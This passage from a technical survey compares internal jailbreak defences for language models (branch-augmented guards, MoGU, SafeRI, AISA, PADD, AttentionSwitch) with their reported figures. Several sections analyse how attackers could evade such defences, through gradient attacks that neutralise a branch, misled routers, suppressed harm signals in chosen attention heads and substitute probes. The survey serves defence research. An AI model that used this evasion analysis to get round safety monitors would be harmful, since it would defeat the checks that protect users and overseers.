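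| Guard | Collection | Attacked texts, no branch | Attacked texts, with branch | Clean texts, with branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2 | XSTest | 15% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2 | AdvBench | 1% | 78% | 94% |

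The abstract gives a rise from at most 5% to about 95%, which matches the BeaverTails results. The average over all six rows rises from 8% to 88%. The branch did worst against attacks that rewrite whole sentences. With Llama Guard 3 on AdvBench, accuracy was 73% against one such attack and 66% against another. This is a concern because many real jailbreaks are also fluent rewordings.

Without the branch, both guards scored 100% on clean texts, so adding it lowered Llama Guard 3's score by eight points and Llama Guard 2's by six. Llama Guard 3 started with a perfect score partly because Lv and colleagues accepted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and human checkers all agreed, which removed the texts that Llama Guard 3 gets wrong. Its eight-point drop therefore occurred on comparatively easy cases. AdvBench consists entirely of harmful requests, so on that dataset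 the guard now misses 8% of the plain harmful requests it used to catch.

Oddly, Llama Guard 3 with the branch caught every AdvBench request that GCG had altered but only 92% of the unaltered ones. The branch may have learned to treat traces of an attack as a sign of harm, in addition to cleaning up the text. If so, it might flag harmless text that contains strange strings, such as a fragment of computer code. The paper gives no separate false positive rate that would settle this.

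An ablation, which removes or varies one part of a design to see what it contributes, showed that the attention correction substantially improved accuracy under attack. On BeaverTails, with Llama Guard 3 and five of the attacks, accuracy was between 58% and 72% when the branch corrected only the embeddings. Adding the attention correction in every fifth layer raised it to between 94% and 98%. Using it in every layer did no better. The version without attention correction had already lost six points on clean texts, so most of the loss there came from the embedding branch or the filter. Lv and colleagues did not test these two separately.

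The tests used the same kinds of attacks and texts as the training set, drawn from the same three collections. Results from such tests often don't carry over to new prompts. Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the best one's accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones.

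Lv and colleagues do not state that they ran the attacks against a guard with the branch in place. The near-zero scores in the column without a branch suggest that they developed the attacks against the original guards and then ran the same texts through the modified ones. If so, the attacks were static, and the 88% is weak evidence of how well the branch would work against an attacker who knows about it.

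In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught all 50 harmful prompts that GCG had optimised against a chatbot. It caught only one when the attack also targeted the guard, using the guard's weights to lower its harm score.

### Mixing a willing and an unwilling model

*MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents the design closest to a parallel attention stream. The name stands for "mixing of glad and unwilling responders". In every layer, MoGU runs two altered copies of the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. The glad copy comes from training the model to comply with all requests, harmful or harmless, and the unwilling copy comes from training it to refuse them all.

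The copies add few parameters because Du and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a large matrix and trains two thin ones whose product is added to it. For Llama 2 7B, each pair has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix it modifies. In total, the method adds 274 million parameters, which enlarge the model by 3.9%. About 98% of them are in the routers. Each layer's router is a pair of small networks that use the incoming vectors to set a weight between 0 and 1 for each copy.

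If B is the original matrix, G and U are the glad and unwilling changes to it, and h is the vector that comes in, the merged output is

w_g(B + G)h + w_u(B + U)h = (w_g + w_u)Bh + w_g·Gh + w_u·Uh

On the right-hand side, the original computation Bh keeps its normal strength only if the two weights add up to 1, which the formula does not guarantee. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, Bh comes out 20% too large. Du and colleagues addressed this in training. They rewarded the router for good answers and also penalised it whenever the weights departed from 1 and 0 on a harmless instruction, or from 0 and 1 on a harmful one.

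That penalty was essential. On Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama, the average attack success rate over two sets of plain harmful requests and five jailbreak methods was 2.4% with the full design. Without the penalty it was 33.4%, close to the undefended model's 38%. A router trained only on the final answers detected harmful prompts poorly, so the design needed labels showing which prompts were harmful to work well.

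Du and colleagues trained the design on 600 instructions, none of which were jailbreaks. Average attack success across the five jailbreak methods fell from 46.6% to 3.2% on Vicuna and from 70.6% to 11.0% on Falcon, where one method still succeeded 32% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of certain stock refusal phrases. None of the five methods was designed to trick a router.

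To save time, MoGU generates only the first five tokens of each answer, and the original model generates the rest. This relies on the observation that an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The five-token limit also reduces the effect of mistaking a harmless question for a harmful one, but if the unwilling copy causes the answer to open with "I'm sorry, but I", the original model will probably still complete the refusal. If an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful after that, the undefended original model generates the harmful part.

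The first paper reports almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests. On Vicuna the share of answers with a refusal phrase even fell, from 3.6% to 2.1%. The follow-up by Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *MoGU V2*, gives the original design a much worse result on the same model, as well as on some others. These are the shares for harmless requests:

| Model | Undefended | MoGU | MoGU v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
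| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8% | 22.9% | 6.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 4.5% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.1% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

The second version puts routers only in the later half of the layers, which nearly halves the added weights. Du and colleagues chose these layers after training a probe for harmful instructions on each layer and finding that the probes did consistently well in the later half. A reader's comment under *Zero-Shot Alignment* describes something similar in Qwen3-8B, where a head in layer 17 normally triggers refusals but not when the request is in cipher, even though deeper layers still represent the content. If that is right, a gate placed too early will miss requests whose content the model represents only in deeper layers.

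The second version also retrains part of the query and key computation together with the routers, so that the model and the routers adapt to each other. It kept attack success about as low as the original, at 2.8% on Vicuna and 6.6% on Falcon over the seven tests. Most of the excess refusals disappeared, but on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, they were still four times as frequent as without a defence.

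### When the branch is wrong about a harmless prompt

Ideally, a branch that detects no harm in a prompt would leave the model unchanged. None of the three merge rules above guarantees this. Gamma-Guard adds the same multiple of its correction to every text. At best, MoGU routes a harmless prompt to the glad copy, which isn't the original model. In the incongruent adapter, no value of g switches the branch off, because the branch outputs p when g is 1, −n when g is 0, and half their difference when g is 0.5.

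A more cautious rule makes the safety change itself conditional. *SafeRI* (2026), a defence for models that process images and text, replaces a weight matrix W in selected layers by

W + g·(α/r)·BA

where B and A are a pair of thin LoRA matrices, r is the smaller dimension they share, and α sets the strength of the change. A detector sets g to 0 or 1 before each token. While g is 0, the added term vanishes and the model's probabilities are exactly those of the frozen original. When the detector sees a risk, the gate opens for the next token and stays open for several more.

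*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) uses a graded gate, which scales the safety weights by a classifier's harm score. The model performs exactly its original computation only when the score is zero, and a learned score rarely is. *Sysformer* (2025) instead changes the model's input, using an added transformer to rewrite the vectors of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before the frozen model reads them. A mistake in the rewriting can affect the whole answer, because every later token can attend to the rewritten instructions.

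A switch that wrongly opens on 1% of harmless prompts may spoil 100 answers out of 10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. A graded gate that never fully closes alters the computation for all 10,000, mostly without visible effect, and the damage shows up only as slightly worse average scores. A switch is also easier to monitor, because an operator can record each time it opens and count false alarms, as with a probe. With a graded gate, the operator can record the values but must decide how large a value counts as an alarm. Gamma-Guard's γ can't be used to raise an alarm because it is the same for every text.

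### What an attacker gains

An attacker facing a separate detector has to get the model to answer and evade the detector at the same time. With white-box access, this usually requires two measures of progress, one for the model's answer and one for the detector's score, as in the attack on Llama Guard 3 in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. With a merged branch, one measure may be enough. The branch helps compute the answer, so the gradient of the answer already includes the branch's influence. An ordinary gradient attack on the complete model therefore searches for prompts that neutralise the branch, even if the attacker doesn't know the branch exists.

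A switch like SafeRI's interrupts this gradient, because a small change in the prompt usually leaves g unchanged at 0 or 1. That may defeat an automatic attack without making the defence stronger. The detector computes a score before applying the threshold, and an informed attacker can use the gradient of that score instead.

Detection inside the model may still make it harder for an attacker to both evade the detector and get a harmful answer. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* argues that a separate guard is easier to evade because an attacker can work on the guard and the model largely independently. Its own detector, LADE, still caught 24 of the 50 prompts under an attack aimed at it, while the best separate guard caught 11. A router that reads the model's own vectors might benefit in the same way, since a prompt that hides its meaning from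 the router may also hide it from the layers that write the answer. However, LADE's result comes from a single attack on one model, and no comparable test has been published for the merged branches in Gamma-Guard or the incongruent adapter.

A graded gate also gives attackers with black-box access more feedback than an outright block, which shows only that the request failed. They can compare how evasive successive answers are to judge whether they are getting closer to a jailbreak. Iterative methods such as PAIR use this kind of feedback.

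Anyone who holds the weights can remove most of these branches as easily as they can remove a probe. Fixing SafeRI's gate at zero restores the original model exactly, which protects harmless prompts but also makes the defence easy to disable. MoGU has an additional risk because one of its two copies was trained to comply with harmful requests. If an attacker misleads the router, the first words of the answer come from a model that is less safe than the original.

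## AISA and the harm signals in existing attention heads

A jailbreak can make a model answer a harmful request without removing every internal sign that the request is harmful. Some detectors read the remaining signs from the model's existing attention heads, without adding a branch.

### Suppressed and strengthened heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, had looked for the heads that a model's refusals depend on. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied what happens to such heads when a jailbreak succeeds, mainly in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

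They started from the refusal direction, which is the average of a model's activations on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that a model stops refusing if somebody removes this direction from its activations. Yin and colleagues took the direction from a middle layer and traced it back through the weights to each head up to that layer. This gave them a direction r for every head, and they scored the head on a prompt x with a dot product:

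s(x) = o(x) · r

Here o(x) is the head's output at the end of the instruction. A high score means that the head contributes to a refusal.

They computed the scores for harmless instructions, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answered. Successful jailbreaks were rare. About 10,000 attempts yielded 378 usable pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

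To compare a head's scores on two sets of prompts, they measured how far the distributions p₁ and p₂ overlap:

OVL = ∫ min(p₁(s), p₂(s)) ds

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. Yin and colleagues counted a head as responsive to harm if its scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They then compared the head's scores for plain harmful requests with its scores for jailbreak versions of the same requests. They classed the head as stable if the overlap was above 0.5. If it was below, they classed the head as suppressed when its scores fell under attack and strengthened when they rose. They call these "Adversarially Compromised Heads" and "Safety-Aligned Heads".

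| Model | Heads examined | Stable | Suppressed | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

Most of the suppressed heads are in the first four layers, and most of the strengthened ones are in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the cutoff. In Llama 3, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of suppressed heads from 7 to 45 and the number of strengthened heads from 8 to 51. The heads probably vary continuously, with no natural boundary between the groups.

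To test whether suppression causes jailbreaks, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and subtracted 0.8r from the outputs of suppressed heads. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2. Doing it to all the suppressed heads raised the rate to 99.5% and 84%, compared with 4% and 10% for the same number of random heads. Suppressing a few heads is enough to cause a jailbreak, though real attacks may also work in other ways. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, eight heads made almost no difference, and a similar result took about 40.

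Another experiment weakened the strengthened heads during successful jailbreaks. The average size of the signal in the middle layers fell by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. These heads therefore supply some of the signal that survives a jailbreak, but most of it remained after they were weakened. The jailbreaks alone had already reduced the signal by more, to 44% below its level for the plain requests in Llama 2 and 28% below in Llama 3.

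Yin and colleagues also worked out which words in a jailbreak affect each group of heads. The words of the original request had nearly the same effect on suppressed and strengthened heads. But the template, the text the attacker wrapped around the request, lowered the scores of suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of strengthened heads by about as much. The strengthened heads therefore respond at least partly to the style of known jailbreaks. A new kind of template might affect them differently, and a harmless prompt with similar wording, such as an elaborate role-play, might also raise their scores.

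### A detector without training

Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads many parts of the model, including but not limited to these heads. It projects each part's output onto the refusal direction and converts the result to z, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. It then averages the m highest values:

Z = (1/m) Σ z

If Z exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt. No classifier needs training, but Yin and colleagues used labelled prompts to choose the parts, m and the threshold. For Llama 3 8B, the detector averages the top 875 of 1,055 parts, which is more parts than the model's 1,024 attention heads, so the score draws on much of the model rather than on a few robust heads.

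The AISA paper tested its detector on ten collections of prompts and scored it by F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless labels. For the harmful label, F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With Llama 3 8B, the detector scored 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison. The small lead over WildGuard comes mostly from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations. WildGuard did slightly better on all three collections of jailbreaks. The detector helped more with models that refuse less reliably, and raised the score for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 0.470 to 0.853.

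The detector passed only 42% of a set of harmless requests chosen because safety systems often refuse them. That was better than Llama 3's own 33%, but so many false alarms would still make the detector hard to use as an automatic block. Yin and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the detector.

### Recognising harm and writing the refusal

If a model can recognise harm and still answer, recognition and refusal must be at least partly separate. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

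For recognition, they trained linear probes on what each layer's attention and feed-forward network add to the residual stream. For refusal, they converted the residual stream into next-token scores at each step and compared words that begin refusals with words that begin compliant answers:

RES = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

The first sum runs over the scores of refusal words and the second over those of compliance words. If the refusal words are three times as likely in total as the compliance words, RES is log 3, or about 1.1. The change in RES when a part of the model adds its output shows how much that part contributes to the refusal. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so a part that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal would score zero.

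Probes on attention outputs recognised harm better than probes on feed-forward outputs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. Refusals came mainly from feed-forward networks near the end of the model. Further training didn't consistently improve recognition of harm, but it increased the feed-forward contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of models. The median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

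In six models that reason before answering, harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only at the start of the answer. Weng and colleagues also altered the attention outputs, which changed the tendency to refuse. Much of that change disappeared when they restored the later feed-forward outputs to their original values, which supports a causal path from attention to the feed-forward networks.

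These results may explain why an uncensored model lacked the clusters that the Hidden State Filter relies on. The filter uses only the last layer, and further training adds most of the tendency to refuse near the end of the network. The clusters may therefore have reflected an upcoming refusal, and the uncensored model may still have detected harm in earlier layers.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, found a similar sequence by another method. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and looked for heads that attend more to the harmful word. These "detection heads" lie mostly in the early and middle layers. They are followed by "safety neurons", single units in the feed-forward networks, and "refusal heads", attention heads that help to produce the refusal. Switching off the detection heads weakened the refusal heads, and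 switching off the safety neurons weakened them more. Multiplying the outputs of all three by fixed factors raised the share of safe answers under GCG attacks from 43.2% to 69.7%, averaged over six models. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.7%. Other defences learn how much to scale each head instead of using fixed factors.

The papers agree that attention registers harm early and that other parts of the model later turn this signal into a refusal. Chu and colleagues also found attention heads that help produce the refusal, while Weng and colleagues found that attention as a whole contributes little to it. Both findings can be true, because Weng and colleagues added up the heads in each layer, and the layers that pushed against refusal slightly outweighed those that pushed for it. Such a total could easily hide the effect of a few refusal heads.

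A more important difference concerns what survives a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them. But they scored heads by their contribution to a refusal direction, so their "harmful features" mix recognition of harm with refusal. Weng and colleagues measured the two separately and found that some jailbreaks leave recognition fairly strong and weaken only refusal, while with others both signals are weak. A detector that reads recognition should do well against the first kind but may miss the second.

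### How AISA chooses its heads

*AISA*, short for "Awakening Intrinsic Safety Awareness" (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026), combines a detector in the attention heads with a change to the model's output. The study began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B retrained to remove its refusals. Over 45% of its answers to harmful requests were still refusals or only slightly helpful, which suggested that it retained some ability to recognise harm.

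To locate the harm signals, the AISA study trained linear probes at 15 places in every layer. Probes at most of these places were at least as accurate as published guard models, which scored below 82% on the same benchmark. Probes on the outputs of individual heads had the lowest average accuracy, but those on the best heads were more accurate than probes anywhere else in the model. A detector that uses head outputs therefore depends on choosing the right heads.

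They then followed the predictions from token to token. In their example, the standing instructions at the start, which encourage helpfulness, shifted the predictions towards "harmless", and the predictions then changed with the content of the user's prompt. At the last few tokens, which belong to the chat format rather than the user's text, the heads' predictions converged. Song and colleagues later measured many prompts and found this convergence for malicious prompts but not for harmless ones. Even without convergence, the last token before the answer is a convenient place to read the signal, because attention at that position can cover the entire prompt.

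AISA therefore trains a separate linear probe for each head on the head's output at that token, a vector of 128 numbers. The training data were about 8,000 prompts, including nine kinds of jailbreak. Song and colleagues ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on separate validation prompts and kept the best 16. The risk score q is the plain average of the 16 probes' probabilities. Together, these probes have 2,064 learned numbers, which take up about four kilobytes.

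Accuracy rose quickly as AISA used more heads, then peaked and declined. The decline was slight in standard models and clearer in uncensored ones. Most of the chosen heads were in the middle layers, though the choice shifted to later layers in strongly safety-trained models.

### From risk score to refusal

Song and colleagues use q to adjust the logits, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. There are two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.85:

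- **q up to 0.4:** the logits stay as they are, so the model answers exactly as it would without AISA.
- **q between 0.4 and 0.85:** AISA mixes the logits l with a vector c that favours the words of a standard refusal. The result is (1 − λ)l + λc, where λ grows with q.
- **q of 0.85 or more:** AISA forces the model to give the standard refusal and stop.

Suppose only two first words are possible, "Sure" with a logit of 3 and "Sorry" with a logit of 1, and c gives them 0 and 6. Without AISA, the model outputs "Sure" 88% of the time. At λ = 0.25, both logits are 2.25 and the words are equally likely. At λ = 0.5, the logits are 1.5 and 3.5, and the model outputs "Sorry" 88% of the time.

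Most merged branches alter the computation for every prompt, while AISA leaves prompts with a low score unchanged. Results on tests of mathematics and general knowledge were therefore almost the same with and without it. The middle range of scores is meant to allow partial help with ambiguous requests. Prompts in this range need some extra computation because AISA compares several possible continuations to keep the language fluent.

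Lowering the first threshold makes the defence stricter. With the standard Llama 3.1 8B, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.15 reduced the average harm score on one collection from 1.30 to 1.12, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also raised false refusals from 14 to 47 on the 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

### How AISA performed

The experiments covered 13 datasets, 12 models and 14 competing methods (nine detectors and five complete defences). As a detector on Llama 2 13B, AISA averaged 92.05% accuracy over the 13 datasets, compared with 92.00% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which read the same prompts as text. On Llama 3.1 8B, AISA reached 91.9%. GradSafe, the gradient-based detector that did poorly in the tests by Hong and colleagues, reached 83.2% here.

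Five of the 13 datasets come from the same sources as AISA's training data. This overlap apparently gave AISA no advantage over GPT-5-mini, since AISA on Llama 2 13B and GPT-5-mini both average 94.0% on the other eight. On AEGIS-2, a broad collection of unsafe and safe prompts, AISA scored 75% and GPT-5-mini scored 80%. Song and colleagues attribute half of AISA's success to their training data, and other detectors also improved when trained on it.

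For the complete defence, Song and colleagues didn't report an attack success rate. They used StrongREJECT, a method that rates each answer from 1 (refused) to 5 (fully harmful), and applied AISA mainly to models with little or no safety training. These are average scores on their own mixed collection, which includes jailbreaks, and on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Collection | No defence | With AISA | Standard version of the model |
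|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, uncensored | Mixed | 2.66 | 1.54 | 2.45 |
| Mistral 7B, uncensored | HarmBench | 3.07 | 1.05 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | Mixed | 2.51 | 1.99 | 1.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | HarmBench | 2.75 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for malicious use | Mixed | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for malicious use | HarmBench | 2.43 | 1.05 | 1.34 |

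The last column shows the developer's version of each model for general use, without AISA. AISA did better than Mistral's light safety training but worse than Llama 2's much stricter training. In all three models, it was less effective on the mixed collection than on HarmBench, so jailbreaks still weaken it. Models with AISA falsely refused requests about as often as the undefended models.

AISA also recognised jailbreaks developed against a different model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly classified 98.9% of one test set when the attacks targeted Mistral and 97.6% when they targeted Llama 2. This is evidence that the signal doesn't depend on one model's weaknesses, but the attacks were static, and the main text reports no test with an attacker who knew which heads AISA reads.

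### PADD compares a prompt with itself

*PADD* (Bao, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the "Prefix-based Attention Divergence Detector", detects jailbreaks from attention weights instead of the heads' outputs. It runs each prompt through the model twice, once as written and once after a short paragraph that tells the model to be safe and refuse harmful requests. Bao, Niu and colleagues expect this prefix to change the attention pattern of a jailbreak more than that of a harmless prompt.

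For each run, PADD averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. It then drops the weights on the prefix, so that both runs cover the same tokens, and applies a softmax to make the remaining weights sum to 1 again. The softmax discards much of the signal, because attention weights are already between 0 and 1 and a softmax makes such numbers nearly equal. In a 100-token prompt, a token that had half the attention ends up with less than 2%. Dividing each weight by the total would have kept the proportions.

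PADD computes two numbers from the results. The first measures how much the prefix changes the last token's attention:

K = Σ q(i) log(q(i) / r(i))

Here q(i) is the weight on token i without the prefix, and r(i) is the weight with it. If the weights on three tokens change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, K is 0.007. If they change instead to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, K is 0.18.

The other number, H, measures how much the prefix changes the spread of attention, averaged over all tokens in the prompt. Bao and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to have a high K and a low H, as if attention stayed fixed on a few words in most of the prompt but shifted at the end. PADD blocks a prompt if its risk score, K/H, exceeds a threshold. The threshold ranges from 23 for Qwen3 8B to 262 for Vicuna 13B, so each model needs its own calibration.

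Bao and colleagues tested four kinds of jailbreak on four open models and compared PADD with other defences, including their own reconstruction of the Hidden State Filter (HSF):

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With PADD | With HSF | False refusals, PADD | False refusals, HSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0% | 10.4% |
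| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 18.8% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 44.5% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 10.4% |

The false refusal rates come from XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Zero false refusals in 250 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, so these results don't show that PADD could screen all the traffic of a large service. When Bao and colleagues recalibrated the threshold for Llama 3 on parts of the calibration data, attack success averaged 2.0% and false refusals 6.7%, both somewhat higher than in the main test.

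The wording of the prefix matters a lot. Replacing it with a row of "#" signs raised the average attack success rate from 1.8% to 21.4%. Leaving out K raised the rate to 11.6%, and leaving out H raised it only to 3.2%. The second run through the model added about 0.4 seconds per prompt on four graphics cards, compared with 3 to 29 seconds for a complete answer.

PADD has no chosen heads to keep secret, but an attacker could know its formula and its prefix, which the paper prints in full. In a caption, Bao and colleagues call the attack success rates "adaptive", but they describe no attack designed to keep PADD's score low. Two of the four kinds of jailbreak in the test also appear in the calibration data.

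### Would the signal survive an attack aimed at it?

The jailbreaks in all these experiments were designed only to get an answer from the model. An attacker with that aim can stop as soon as the model complies, even if the remaining heads still register harm. Attackers therefore didn't need to remove the signals that survived, but they might be able to if they tried.

The best reason to expect the signal to survive is that a model has to understand a request to answer it. Song and colleagues argue similarly that malicious prompts, however they are worded, share the goal of obtaining harmful content, and that this goal leaves detectable traces. But a model can understand a request without classifying it as harmful. To explain how a lock works, it must represent locks and tools, but not necessarily whether the question comes from a locksmith or a burglar. AISA's probes depend on distinctions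 of that kind.

Evidence also suggests that attacks can weaken these signals without targeting them. The jailbreaks that Yin and colleagues studied cut the signal in Llama 2's middle layers by nearly half. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) measured the combined influence of the eight heads that most affected safety for each prompt in Llama 2, and found it much lower for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one family of attacks bypassed an important head almost completely. Other attacks deliberately draw attention away from the words that reveal harm.

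An attacker wouldn't have to suppress the harm signal in all 16 of AISA's heads. If nine of them scored 0 and the other seven 0.9, q would be 0.39, and AISA would leave the answer unchanged. However, Song and colleagues found signs of harm almost everywhere in the model. A prompt that suppresses the signal in 16 known heads may still be detectable elsewhere, so a defender could read more places or change the selection from time to time. Whether this would help depends on how far one prompt can lower the scores of many probes at once, which none of these experiments measured.

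Keeping the choice of heads secret may give little protection. Song and colleagues trained probes on different versions of Llama 3.1, including the standard, uncensored and malicious ones, and found that many of the probes were clearly similar. An attacker who knows which public model a service is built on could therefore train substitute probes on that model and develop prompts against them. In the 2017 tests on image classifiers, attackers using only a substitute detector could get most altered pictures past the real one.

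## AttentionSwitch and the scaling of selected heads

AISA reads 16 attention heads but changes only the model's output scores. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead strengthens some heads and weakens others while the model reads a prompt. It uses each head's own query vector to determine how much to scale that head.

### One factor per head and token

The model stays frozen. For each selected head and each token of the prompt, AttentionSwitch multiplies the head's output o by a positive number α:

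ô = α·o, where α = exp[λ·tanh(w·q̃ / √d + b)]

Here q̃ is the head's query vector for that token, rescaled so that the squares of its entries average 1, and d is the number of entries. Each head has its own learned weights w and constant b. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and λ is log 5, α lies between 1/5 and 5. When the score is zero, α is 1 and the head works as before.

The part inside the tanh, w·q̃/√d + b, is a linear probe on the query vector. AttentionSwitch uses the probe's score directly to set the strength of the head, whereas other designs pass the score to a threshold or an operator and leave the response to something else. Training adjusts the weights only according to the model's final answers, without labels marking individual query vectors as harmful or harmless.

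Because α is a single positive number, it can change the length of a head's output but not its direction, though the direction of the sum of several heads' outputs can still change. In a small example, the residual stream has two numbers. A larger first number makes a refusal more likely, and a larger second number makes an answer more likely. The stream starts at (1, 1), head A adds to the first number, and head B adds to the second. The example uses d = 4 and b = 0, with w = (1.1, 0.9, 0, 0) for head A and w = (−1.1, −0.9, 0, 0) for head B. For simplicity, both heads have the same query vector.

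- **A harmful request in a jailbreak** gives q̃ = (1, 1, 1, 1). Head A scores 1, so its α is 3.4, and head B scores −1, so its α is 0.29. Unscaled, the heads would add (2, 0) and (0, 3), for a total of (3, 4), and the model would answer. Scaled, they bring the total to (7.8, 1.9), and the model refuses.
- **A harmless request** gives q̃ = (1, −1, 1, 1). The scores are 0.1 and −0.1, and the factors are 1.17 and 0.85. Unscaled, the heads would add (0.5, 0) and (0, 3), for a total of (1.5, 4). Scaled, they bring it to (1.6, 3.6), and the model still answers.

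Like other graded gates, the switch almost always changes the computation for a harmless request at least slightly. For the harmful request, it works only if head A still adds something towards a refusal, because multiplying an output of zero by five would change nothing. The method therefore needs heads that keep signalling harm during a jailbreak, and Yin and colleagues found that some do.

AttentionSwitch runs only while the model reads the prompt. It influences the answer through the probabilities for the answer's first token and through the prompt's cached keys and values. Because the switch does not run while the model writes the rest of the answer, it adds little delay. An answer takes about 202 milliseconds, compared with 197 without the switch. For the same reason, the switch does not react if an answer turns harmful halfway through.

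### Choosing the heads and the factors together

The training loss for a prompt x with a target answer y of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

The loss is low when the model, with the switch in place, gives each token of the target a high probability. The target is a refusal in the model's own style for harmful prompts and the undefended model's answer for harmless ones.

Obidov and colleagues fix the number of scaled heads, K, in advance instead of adding a penalty to the loss for using many heads. By default, K is 20% of all heads, or about 205 of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each head has a learned selection score. At every training step, the method adds random noise to the scores and applies scaling factors to the K heads with the highest results. Because of the noise, heads just below the cutoff are sometimes selected, so training can test whether they are useful.

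Selecting the top K heads, like using an on-off gate, gives no useful gradient, so the method replaces the hard selection with K·softmax(z/τ) only when computing the gradient. Here z is the noisy scores and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Training first adjusts the factors with all heads active, then the factors and the selection together, and finally only the factors of the selected heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, the finished switch has about 26,000 learned parameters.

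Earlier methods first chose which heads to change and then learned how to change them. Obidov and colleagues object that the best heads to adjust may depend on the adjustment. In their tests, choosing the heads first raised the average attack success rate from 3.4% to 7.4%, and replacing the query-dependent factors with one fixed factor per head raised it to 17.1%. With fixed factors, the rate rose from 0.4% to 1.9% on Llama 3.1 and from 8.4% to 43.7% on OpenChat, an open model with seven billion weights.

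In these comparisons, the models answered nearly the same share of harmless prompts helpfully. A fixed factor acts on harmful and harmless prompts alike, so it probably can't make refusal much more likely without making ordinary answers worse. The gap between fixed and query-dependent factors is good evidence that the query-dependent ones detect something about the prompt. MoGU's routers, by contrast, detected harm poorly when they learned only from final answers.

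Scaling each of the 128 numbers in a head's output separately, which can change the output's direction, stopped about as many attacks as scaling them all by a single factor. But it raised false refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts from 10.1% to 12.7%. Preserving the direction therefore seems to help mainly with harmless prompts.

### Results with 30 training examples

Obidov and colleagues tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine kinds: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, PAIR, and six automatic methods that use gradients. They used two training sets, one with 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts and one with 60 of each. The harmful training prompts included only plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, one of the gradient methods. WildGuard judged the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 97% of a sample. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that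 the models did not refuse. DDPO is an earlier defence from the same group that adds learned vectors to the input of one layer.

| Model | No defence | AttentionSwitch, 30 examples | AttentionSwitch, 120 examples | DDPO, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 38.3% | 7.9% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
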